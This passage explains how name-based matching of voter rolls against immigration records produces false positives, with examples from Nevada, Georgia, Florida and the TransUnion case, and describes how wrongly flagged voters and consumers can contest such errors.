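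SAVE can still be useful when officials investigate the results. Utah used it in April 2026 to check more than two million voter records and reported 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely noncitizens. The Bipartisan Policy Center's study concludes that SAVE performs poorly as the "sole arbiter" of citizenship but is valuable as a first screen.

A federal judge blocked the expanded system in June 2026, ruling that it broke privacy law. The government responded that her order made it harder to detect ineligible voters and undermined public confidence in elections. On 25 September the Supreme Court let the system resume while the case continues. The majority said the order had prevented checks on individual voters that the law allows. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, saying that the majority had not considered the harm to citizens, particularly recently naturalised ones, whose registrations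 states might cancel.

### Matching without a Social Security number

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also used other methods to search some states' voter files for noncitizens. In July 2026 President Trump announced that his administration had found more than 250,000 noncitizens on the rolls of Nevada and three other states. For *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated*, Joffe-Block and Parks (2026) obtained a recording of a call in which federal officials explained the Nevada figure. The officials had taken names, birth dates, addresses and phone numbers from the state's public voter file and tried to match them to immigration records.

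DHS had announced close to 16,000 noncitizens in Nevada. On the call, an official described this as "the ceiling", and the next day the department sent the state 185 voter numbers it was confident about, roughly 1% of the original figure. More than 14,000 voters still needed review, so the final share could be much higher. Nevada could not check even the 185, because DHS declined to say which details had matched.

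Chance matches can occur between two lists as well as within one. If 500 Nevada voters shared a name with 1,000 people in the immigration records, and both groups' birth dates were spread over 60 years, about 23 pairs would share a birth date by chance. Addresses and phone numbers help rule out these false matches, but not if one list has a person's old address. Even a correct match doesn't prove that a voter is a noncitizen, since naturalised citizens may still have an immigration file.

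Becker, an election expert quoted in NPR's *Trump's noncitizen voter data remains a mystery* (2026), says that matching without a unique identifier would create "an ungodly number of false positives". Florida's experience supports him. In 2012 the state listed about 180,000 potential noncitizens, but the list shrank dramatically when officials examined it, according to PolitiFact. Sometimes a list also covers the wrong people, as in Georgia, where most of the roughly 2,500 "noncitizen voters" that DHS reported had applied to register but were not registered (Groves, 2026, *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all*).

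### What a false match costs, and how to contest it

Voters whom SAVE flags may have to prove their citizenship quickly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some states give them only a month, while others suspend their registrations immediately. In NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025), a Texas voter named Nel describes getting a notice to prove his citizenship although he had a passport and had been voting for almost ten years. Voters who have moved or overlook the notice may discover the problem only at the polling station.

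She can contest the flag by sending the election office a copy of her passport, birth certificate or naturalisation certificate. If her name is missing on election day, federal law entitles her to cast a provisional ballot, which officials count only if they later confirm that she was eligible. She can also ask the Social Security Administration to update its record, because otherwise the next check may flag her again. Federal law bars states from removing voters systematically in the 90 days before a federal election, but states can still decide individual cases during that time.

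Commercial matches can do similar damage. In 2011 a Nissan dealer in California refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because a TransUnion credit report listed him as a potential match to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first names and surnames, not birth dates. It had put similar alerts in the files of 8,184 other people in the group that sued. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to a business could claim damages over the false alerts. The court found that the alerts had not yet caused the other 6,332 concrete harm.

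American law gives people a way to correct reports used for decisions about credit, jobs, insurance or housing. A business that turns someone down because of such a report must tell them and name the agency that supplied it. They can then see their file and dispute errors in it, and the agency usually has 30 days to investigate. Someone with a common name can help by supplying a middle name, birth date or old addresses to distinguish them from others with the same name.

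Most advertising profiles fall outside these rules. Open Society Foundations' *Data Brokers in an Open Society* (2016) describes American privacy law as a patchwork that covers particular sectors and leaves much consumer data largely unregulated. People seldom learn which labels brokers have given them, so they have little chance to object. Since 2026 Californians have been able to send a deletion request to all of the state's registered brokers at once. Such a request can remove a wrong label without proof that it is wrong, but it doesn't help someone who fails an identity check because the broker has no record of her.
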